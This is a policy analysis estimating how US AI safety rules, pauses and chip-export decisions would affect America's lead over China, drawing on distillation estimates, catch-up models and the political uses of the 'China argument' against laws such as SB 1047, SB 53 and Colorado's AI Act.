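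Slowing down without stopping avoids some of this risk. In Gan's model, a leader that gives 0.86% of its compute to capability research never falls behind, because the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at full speed. If the leader gives 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the model assumes that learning from the leader initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. The lead would also shrink to almost nothing well before China, the follower, overtook.

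AI Futures Project's members are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about starting now. Some think it would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit. Pausing early would use up some of the lead over China before the most dangerous period. But it would also give companies time to improve security, and the lead is worth less if China can steal the models.

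### Pausing together

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, so the pause can last longer than the leading country's lead. The difficulty is that either country could cheat. Amodei argues that any agreement needs strong verification, or must be narrow enough that breaking it wouldn't give the cheater a decisive military advantage. He thinks limits on particular dangerous uses would be much easier to agree on than a limit on the overall pace of AI development. Finke describes proposals that would let each signatory halt AI development by withholding a key to the others' AI infrastructure.

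A follower that cheats also catches up faster the longer the pause lasts, because both countries' compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.7 months. Its rival therefore has less time to detect the breach and respond, so the two countries have to spend more on monitoring.

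Gan calculates how long an agreement could last before the monitoring it needs would cost the countries more than they gain from cooperating. In his main example, it could last just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These results depend on values for cooperation, cheating and racing that Gan chose for illustration. Still, AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement has the US and China pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as Gan's example allows even with monitoring at half the cost.

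## How much of a US slowdown China would share

A US slowdown would also slow China to some extent, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who sometimes goes faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

The shared slowdown, s, is the fraction of a US delay that China also suffers. The effect on the lead is then

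loss of lead = US delay × (1 − s)

The table applies this to a seven-month lead and a six-month US delay.

| Shared slowdown | China's delay | Lead lost | Lead left | US delay that would use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| One half | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 6 months | None | 7 months | No limit |

People who expect China to continue at its present rate assume that s is zero. The fraction can also be greater than one, in which case the measure delays China by more than it delays the US, and the US lead grows.

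### How Chinese developers follow

The best-documented way to follow a leading developer is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target a particular skill through the prompts it sends to the stronger model. Distillation also spares the follower much of the expensive trial and error of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

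Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had detected three of them using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. The same month, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy (quoted in PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous*, 2026). These figures measure how much data the companies took, but not how much it improved their models.

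Followers also pick up methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing employers and reconstructing other laboratories' inventions from public information. Once one laboratory shows that an approach works, others can focus on it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although its developers had published few details. Spies can also steal methods or whole models.

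Waiting also makes training cheaper. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which the sellers often offer more widely and at a far lower price some months later. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Chinese developers also buy logs of other customers' conversations with American models. The same article mentions that an American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data.

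### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most detailed attempt to measure China's dependence comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. ChinaTalk, which used the estimate in an analysis published in December 2026, describes three steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
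2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage should put the US about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this step on the limited evidence available, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven. ChinaTalk suspects cheap data, theft and borrowed methods add to the 6.5 months, and concludes that China would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US at all.

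The 13-month estimate depends heavily on how one converts compute into time. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP values each doubling at 3.25 months. That matches growth in effective compute of about 13-fold a year, close to the fifteenfold growth used earlier for chips and algorithms together. If only the fivefold growth in training compute counted, the same advantage would be worth almost 21 months, and following would have to account for 14 of them.

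The compute ratio is also uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which draws on reports of chip spending in 2025, discusses a fivefold American advantage. At IFP's rate, this would amount to 7.5 months, and distillation would explain only about one month. The two ratios may not be comparable, since IFP compares the top laboratories and *Why America Wins* seems to compare whole countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that argues for stricter chip controls, cites an estimate of an elevenfold advantage if the US tightens them.

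The third step has the weakest evidence. DeepSeek distilled its own model, whose reasoning it could read in full, into much smaller ones. A company that distils Claude sees less of the reasoning and wants a model almost as good as Claude, which is harder than making a small model better at mathematics.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft has also estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. But this may not be independent support, because Khan was at IFP when he co-wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and colleagues. ChinaTalk says other estimates are broadly similar but vary a good deal. Half the gap is a reasonable central figure, but inputs that serious analysts have used are compatible with anything from one to 14 months.

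### From China's dependence to the shared slowdown

IFP's estimate describes the gap while both countries are at full speed, so it doesn't directly show how much China would slow down if the US did. If following always recovers half the gap that compute would otherwise create, a six-month US slowdown would cut the gap without following from 13 months to seven, and the actual lead from 6.5 months to 3.5. The US would lose three months of lead from a six-month slowdown, so s would be one half.

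Suppose instead that following is always worth 6.5 months. The lead then falls from 6.5 months to half a month, and s is zero. This can't last long, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist, but it could be roughly true for the first few months, while China can still learn a lot from existing American models.

Gan's catch-up equation from the previous section lies between these two cases, because the follower learns less as the gap shrinks. Suppose half of China's progress comes from following, the US leads by seven months, and the US halts for six. China makes 4.9 months of progress during the halt, which cuts the lead to 2.1 months, so it shares just under a fifth of the delay. Even if 80% of its progress came from following, it would share only 28%.

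China would share much more of a long, mild slowdown. If the US moved at 80% of its former speed, and half of China's progress again came from following the US, China would have shared a third of the accumulated delay after one year and nearly two thirds after three. The lead would shrink and level off at about 4.2 months, because China would eventually slow to the American pace. The lead would hold there only while the US moved faster than China could on its own.

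It seems reasonable to assume that China would share between a fifth and a half of the slowdown from a six-month halt, which would leave the US two to four months ahead. These figures are of little help in estimating how long China would then need to catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this depends on future compute and talent, which the usual measure of the gap leaves out.

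### Limits on research and holds on releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing American AI that would affect China very differently. One is to limit the compute that laboratories use for research, or their use of AI to do that research. American companies would still release each model when it was ready, so Chinese developers could keep copying the new models, but the frontier would move more slowly. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason the loss would be limited is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. At IFP's rate, giving up half of all American compute would shorten the 13-month lead by only 3.25 months.

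Stricter limits could still eliminate the US lead. The nine-month lag on research models delays the end of Gan's scenario by about seven and a half months. If China shared half of that delay, the lead would shrink by just under four months. Leaving only 5% of compute for capability research delays the end by about 15 months, and a seven-month lead would be gone even if China shared half of that. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore plausible for moderate limits but too optimistic for the strictest ones.

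The other possibility is a longer hold on each finished model before its public release. As with the release gates described earlier, the laboratory loses little time, but Chinese developers have to wait for new models to distil. In ChinaTalk's example, a six-month hold delays China's access to new models by about six months, so the balance between the two countries hardly changes. According to ChinaTalk, such holds would probably preserve the true gap, counting unreleased models, and might even widen it.

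Gan's equation supports this, assuming that half of China's progress comes from following and that China follows only released models. The true lead grows from seven months to 8.1 during the first six months of the hold. If American companies also held back every later model for six months, the lead would rise towards 13 months. The US would lose a little speed. On the earlier revenue assumptions, one six-month hold delays the laboratory by about 24 days, which cancels most of the gain in the first six months but little of the later gain.

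A comparison of released models would show the opposite at first, because with no new American releases for six months, the public lead would shrink from 7 months to 2.1 before slowly recovering. Politicians who watched only the public rankings would probably conclude that the hold was giving China the lead, and might end it before it did any good.

The hold gives less protection if Chinese developers can learn from unreleased models. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined government, and anyone who steals a model doesn't have to wait for its release. Trusted partners with early access could also leak a model's outputs.

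### Chinese innovation and American defences

Chinese developers have made important inventions of their own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading research on efficiency, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. Judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although many work outside China.

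The gap between the US and China has also narrowed while the US was going at full speed. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at about six to ten months for most of 2025, and later at four to seven. If China could only follow the US at a fixed distance, it wouldn't gain for long. But more distillation or more rented chips could explain the narrowing just as well as Chinese inventions could, so this doesn't show how fast China would progress on its own.

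ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. It cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find such improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments. This makes China unlikely to overtake the US while the US keeps advancing. But if the US halted, China could overtake it just by continuing to make some progress.

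ByteDance may provide a useful test, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. If ByteDance keeps up with Chinese competitors that still distil, distillation is probably worth less than IFP thinks. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since ByteDance is richer than most of those competitors and can still follow American research in other ways.

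Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The defences might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. If its compute fell by the same share, the lost-compute formula gives a one-off delay of 12–16 days at fivefold annual growth.

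Chinese developers still have ways round the defences. A grey market of resellers offers access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skills less, because customers can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. Chinese companies seem to have copied programming skills the most. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on programming by AI agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic initially reported.

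If the defences work, China will share less of any US slowdown, but the US will also have a larger lead. Suppose China closes only a quarter of the 13-month gap by following the US, instead of half. The US lead eventually grows from 6.5 months to 9.75. A six-month US delay then shortens the lead by 4.5 months instead of three, but the US still ends up 5.25 months ahead, compared with 3.5 months without the defences. IFP recommends countering distillation and closing gaps in chip controls to give the US more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

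### How China might respond

China might respond to a US slowdown by spending more on AI, especially if its leaders thought they could take the lead. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers already have good reason to invest in a self-reliant chip industry. If extra spending doubled China's compute relative to America's, the gap without following would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If following still closed half the gap, the US would lose about 1.6 months of its lead.

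China couldn't quickly produce the extra chips just by spending more. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies would have to smuggle or rent most of the extra compute, unless the US sold it to them. They also have less to spend, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Extra spending looks more dangerous in a slowdown that lasts many years than in a six-month pause.

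China could also slow down for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote their first rules for generative AI. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos might prompt new restrictions. But if those restrictions only delayed releases, Chinese laboratories could keep improving their models in private.

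Chinese commentators give little reason to expect Beijing to slow down just because Washington does. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua dismisses American talk of slowing down as a way to pressure China. He thinks every company wants its competitors to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the safety argument an excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* quotes China Daily calling Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit." The podcast's guest, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, thinks China takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

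Chinese critics also object to the American campaign against distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft. Schaefer reports a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation would be an unfair trade practice.

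Some Chinese executives are more willing to admit that they depend on American work. Zhang reportedly told ByteDance's researchers that distillation reproduces what Claude can already do, so it could keep closing the gap with the US but would hardly let them surpass it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. Neither man said how much China would slow down if the US did, but both seem to think that following limits how far Chinese companies can go. If China does share a US slowdown, it is therefore much more likely to do so because it has less to copy than by choice.

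### Chip exports for comparison

Decisions about selling chips to China can change the US lead by as much as a long pause would. Alexander's 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten cites IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US sold China advanced chips, it would add about twice as much as China.

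The table converts these ratios into months at IFP's rate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage. Each result is what the gap would eventually be if the ratio lasted long enough to apply to all the compute the two countries own, not the gap at the end of 2026.

| Scenario | US advantage in added compute | Gap without following | Lead if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31x | 16 months | 8 months |
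| Smuggling continues | 10x | 11 months | 5.4 months |
| US sells advanced chips | 2x | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

Smuggling shortens the US lead by 2.7 months, almost as much as a six-month pause would if China shared half the delay. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten the lead by a further 3.8 months. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a safety rule that took 2% of it would shorten the lead by about five days, even if China shared none of the delay. Someone who opposes that rule because of China but supports the chip sales is accepting a loss of lead more than 20 times as large.

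IFP's projections are more than a year old. Its estimate of 16 times is more recent, but it measures the compute that laboratories can use rather than the chips each country adds in a year, so one can't simply place it between the first two scenarios. Chinese companies were still getting around the controls in the summer of 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports a White House statement that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

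The US has since made such arrangements harder by tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Reuters has reported that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Both reports suggest a move towards the first scenario, although smuggling could undo part of it. Selling more advanced chips would have the opposite effect.

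Chip controls also make it harder for Chinese companies to follow US ones. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that large-scale distillation takes a lot of compute. But the US lead may not show the controls' full effect. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls restrict a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company with few chips can concentrate them on one excellent model, but it then has fewer left to serve customers or try out new ideas.

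## Does the China argument treat cheap measures as costly ones?

The delays estimated so far range from a few hours to more than a year, so the China argument can be a sound objection to one measure but not to another. Judging how someone uses the argument requires knowing what they were opposing at the time.

The China argument is older than any law on frontier AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting work such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. A researcher at the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

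### From SB 1047 to the calls for a slowdown

In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for stopsb1047.com, a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." If the bill's requirements had added a two-week check before every training run, developers would have lost between two weeks in total and four weeks every year. Even at four weeks a year, and with no delay in China, a seven-month US lead would have lasted more than seven years.

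The website's claim is more plausible for open-weight models. SB 1047's rules on modified copies might have led American companies to stop publishing weights and their users to switch to Chinese models. But the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about a twentieth of that.

David Sacks used the argument against a much lighter measure. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, he said Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without regard to whether China would do the same. The order's main requirement for frontier developers was safety reporting, which delays a developer by ten hours to four days a year on the high estimates used earlier. R1 also doesn't show that the order slowed anyone, since OpenAI released o1, the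 model that R1 rivalled, while the order was in force.

Later in 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China," and a lobbyist who said that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, also warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. The warning applied to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both adopted that year, although it didn't mention them by name.

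By September 2026, the China argument was aimed at a measure that would cause more delay. Amodei had called for slower progress, and at 80% of its former speed the US would lose 2.4 months a year. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that Trump replied that America was leading China and should stay ahead, because "who wins AI wins." In the same remarks he said "We can put guardrails," although he wrote on social media that the only safeguard needed was a strong and smart president. His objection applies to a slowdown, but not to Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside the companies, which might delay a laboratory by four days a year.

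House Speaker Mike Johnson distinguished between measures more clearly. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he rejects a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China," but says that AI needs independent auditors and transparency, measures much like those in Illinois. However, Amodei had asked for slower progress, so in rejecting a moratorium Johnson was answering a stronger proposal than Amodei's. He was less careful in a statement quoted in Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*, where he said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." Such a session could produce anything from a reporting duty to a long pause.

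Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was answering people who oppose data centres near their homes. If local opposition cut the growth of compute from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, it would delay American developers by 24 days every year, six times the high estimate for a transparency law. The China argument is therefore stronger against local opposition to data centres than against most safety rules.

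A week later, Bessent told a House committee that it "does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But he didn't use the China argument to oppose liability. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he called liability the best way to guarantee safety.

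| Speaker | Measure under discussion | Plausible delay at the frontier | Does the argument fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopsb1047.com, 2024 | SB 1047 | 2 weeks once to 4 weeks a year | Poorly; better for open-weight models |
| Sacks, 2025 | Biden's safety reporting | 10 hours to 4 days a year | No |
| Trade groups, 2025 | All state AI laws | Days a year now, perhaps weeks if laws diverge | Mostly for adoption |
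| American Edge Project, 2025 | State laws, including SB 53 and RAISE | 10 hours to 4 days a year for each | Not for these two |
| Trump, September 2026 | Amodei's proposals | 2.4 months a year at 80% speed; 4 days for evaluators | For the slowdown only |
| Johnson, September 2026 | A moratorium | Up to its full length, or more | Yes, if China doesn't join |
| Johnson, September 2026 | Any emergency regulation | Hours to more than a year | Too vague to judge |
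| Bessent, September 2026 | Opposition to data centres | 24 days a year if compute grows 4.5-fold | Yes, but this isn't a safety rule |
| Bessent, September 2026 | Liability for developers | Hours to 24 days, once | He doesn't use it here |

Another weakness in the replies to Amodei is that they accept voluntary slowdowns. Johnson said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, Sacks took the same view, and *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Bessent saying that they "can slow down any time they want to." Yet if the leading American laboratories all chose to slow down, the US would lose as much of its lead as if Congress had ordered it. A single company's slowdown would arguably barely affect the country, and companies can reverse a voluntary decision quickly, but the heads of several leading laboratories had just endorsed slowing down together. Johnson, Sacks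 and Bessent therefore seem to object to government compulsion at least as much as to lost time.

### Do small rules grow into large ones?

Someone can accept that SB 53 causes little delay and still oppose it as the first of many rules. Krishnan calls regulation a ratchet, meaning that it only tightens, but governments have both tightened and loosened AI rules since 2024.

At first, AI rules mostly got weaker. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump rescinded Biden's order, and New York softened the RAISE Act. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In May 2026, EU bodies agreed to delay the AI Act's implementation, and Colorado replaced its own AI law with a narrower one.

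Other changes in 2026 made rules stricter. Illinois required a yearly audit, and the federal government began reviewing models after Mythos. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the technology industry's request for a veto. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's plans to toughen the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the largest models. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Its passage is uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

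The timing suggests that dangerous capabilities and accidents, rather than the small rules already in force, led to the stricter rules. The ratchet argument is still partly right, because once one state has written definitions and reporting duties, another can copy them and add an audit, as Illinois did. The FRONTIER Act also uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations.

However, the rules would have to become about seven times as burdensome as the high estimate of four days a year to delay a developer by a month every year. If the burden doubled every two years, this would take nearly six years, and opponents could object to each addition as it was proposed. Legislators who fear that the rules will only get stricter can also write an expiry date into the law.

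In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the same worry to argue for early rules. Governments overreact after disasters, he argues, so a small rule that prevents a disaster may also prevent much harsher rules later. The record doesn't support him especially well either. SB 53 was already in force when the government pulled Fable 5 off the market, and it didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face or the halts that followed.

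### Do many state laws add up?

The large number of state AI bills supports the patchwork objection. CCIA, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But few of these concern the training of frontier models. Strange Loop Canon lists state laws and bills to show how much they differ, including one on deepfakes, one on disclosing training data and one that requires chatbots to say they are AI.

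The three states with frontier laws impose nearly the same duties, so much of the compliance work overlaps. If all 50 states passed such laws, and each one after the first took a tenth as much work as the first, a developer would have 5.9 times the work of complying with a single law. On the high estimate of compliance hours, this would delay it by two and a half days a year, or about 25 days with Alexander's tenfold allowance for complexity and delay. If the laws had nothing in common, the delay would be three weeks a year even without the allowance. A patchwork of state laws could therefore slow a developer substantially, which a single transparency law can't, but only if there were far more of these laws and they differed far more than they do now.

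CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions. Even if they are right, it is mostly about adoption and doesn't show that state laws slow frontier developers.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives a better example of conflicting laws in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He worries most about small businesses, which may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This is a serious problem for those businesses, but they don't train frontier models.

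A patchwork of state laws is also a reason to have one national rule, but the ten-year moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting a federal safety law in their place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that combined federal rules with a three-year ban on certain state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI." Trahan now wants a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand. This would leave states free to respond to new risks, but it would also leave more of the patchwork in place.

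### Hidden friction and close races

Friction could still make a light rule slow AI progress a lot, but nobody has measured this effect. Another defence of the China argument is that in a close race, even a few weeks could decide who first builds AI that rapidly improves itself. If the US led by only a month then, a rule that had delayed it by four days would have cut its lead by an eighth. That would matter, but it would rarely change who was ahead. Krishnan's decision tree includes a similar case, in which AI improves itself and every month counts. He foresees disaster in that case if safety rules slow the US meaningfully, but writes that a small overhead doesn't matter.

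People who think every week of the lead matters should also worry about larger losses. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, though those were probably more powerful than the approved ones. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If they had all arrived, they would almost certainly have affected the lead more than SB 53 does.

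### Colorado's AI Act

The China argument against state laws is strongest when applied to rules on the use of AI. The best-known of these was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Organisations that used such systems would have had to assess them every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal.

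The Act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and that after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it that summer. Some in the industry feared the Act would make technology companies avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions pressure from the Trump administration and the delay in Europe. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

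The new law drops the impact assessments, the required risk-management programme and the general duty of care. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes the duties that remain. An organisation must tell people before it uses an automated system in an important decision. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role, and they can ask for a trained person to review the result. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each. The law also removes an exemption for small businesses, so some firms may have more to do than under the old Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

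Frontier developers can largely avoid these duties. National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that the law exempts a general-purpose language model if the developer doesn't market it for consequential decisions and the developer forbids customers to use it for them. An employer or bank that wants to use AI for these decisions then needs another product and does most of the compliance work.

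Colorado's law could slow adoption a lot without slowing frontier development. If a bank waits three months while its lawyers write notices and its managers train reviewers, its customers get the system three months late, but the developer's next model isn't delayed. The developer might lose some revenue. Colorado has less than 2% of the American population, so if the law cut AI spending there by a tenth, a developer that sold evenly across the country would lose less than 0.2% of its revenue. Even if its compute fell by the same share, the one-off delay would be at most 11 hours, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. If all 50 states passed laws with the same effect, the delay would be about 24 days, and the damage to adoption would be far larger.

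Opponents and supporters of regulation both misuse cost estimates when they treat these laws and frontier safety rules as one subject. An opponent who cites CCIA's $600 billion against SB 53 is applying the cost of slower AI adoption to a law that places no duties on ordinary users of AI. Supporters make a similar mistake if they defend Colorado's original impact assessments with Alexander's figure of 1–2% of training costs, because that figure leaves out the costs to every school, bank and hospital that would have had to do the assessments.

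People use the same terms for both kinds of law. The privacy group EPIC complained that Colorado's replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements." Those requirements mainly involved checking systems for discrimination, while frontier developers test their models for skills such as making biological weapons. Colorado's decision to replace its law is therefore weak evidence that frontier testing is too burdensome.

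The China argument also needs separate evidence about adoption. Alexander thinks China expects to trail in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, schools and weapons sooner. If so, a rule that slows the adoption of AI by American hospitals or manufacturers might matter more than one that delays a model by a week. But the seven-month lead is in models, and there is no equally accepted estimate of who leads in adoption, or by how much.

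### When supporters make the opposite mistake

Supporters of restraint sometimes draw too broad a conclusion from how little testing slows AI progress. The title of Alexander's essay refers to AI safety in general, but its estimate of 1–2% covers only light rules. The strictest compute floors would delay progress by about 15 months, roughly 90 times the delay from losing 2% of training compute. Both kinds of measure are called AI safety, but the small effect of light rules can't be used to defend strict compute floors.

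This mistake is easier to make when a proposal combines several measures. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of extremely dangerous models. Reporting might take a few days a year, but a halt could last for months, and if it covered internal deployment, it would slow research directly. Arbel and Tokson also list cooperation on safety standards beside "measured pacing of frontier development" as options that people overlook when they think of AI development as a race. Both may be good policies, but only pacing is meant to slow frontier development.

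Alexander writes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign. This is a fair description of what they want, but if the US paused alone for six months while waiting for China to agree, it would probably still lose three to five months of a seven-month lead. The loss would be less than six months because part of the delay would also affect China. If China then signed, the agreement would preserve the smaller lead.

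Some people who want a pause don't specify a mutual one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions William Lawrence, a newly elected congressman who has called for a pause on AI development. Congress can impose a pause on American companies, but China would have to agree to its own. According to Qi, Amodei acknowledged this problem when he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down.

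Some signs suggest that the two governments might cooperate. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in October Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but accepted that closer cooperation with China was desirable. But cooperation could be as modest as sharing information about accidents. A supporter of a pause who counts on China to pause too should make the American pause conditional on China's joining, or include the lost lead among its drawbacks.

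### Money and motives

Companies have reason to use the China argument against rules that would cost them money. Andreessen Horowitz, which funded the campaign against SB 1047, later joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

The other side has financial interests too. Transformer, which documented much of this lobbying, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has also supported think tanks that helped shape export controls, and it has close links with Anthropic. Anthropic, too, cites competition with China when it argues for tighter chip controls, which would restrict its Chinese rivals.

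Sacks and Bessent accuse the leading laboratories of regulatory capture by seeking rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. Bessent adds that the laboratories want to slow down in exchange for an exemption from liability. FedScoop traces part of this claim to Amodei's request for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, which is much less than an exemption from liability for harm. But OpenAI did support an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability.

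The charge of regulatory capture can be tested by checking whom a law covers, which is easier than judging anyone's sincerity. Most duties in SB 53 fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they can hardly hold back a start-up. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model could hold start-ups back, because a large company can afford to wait for approval much longer than a small one.
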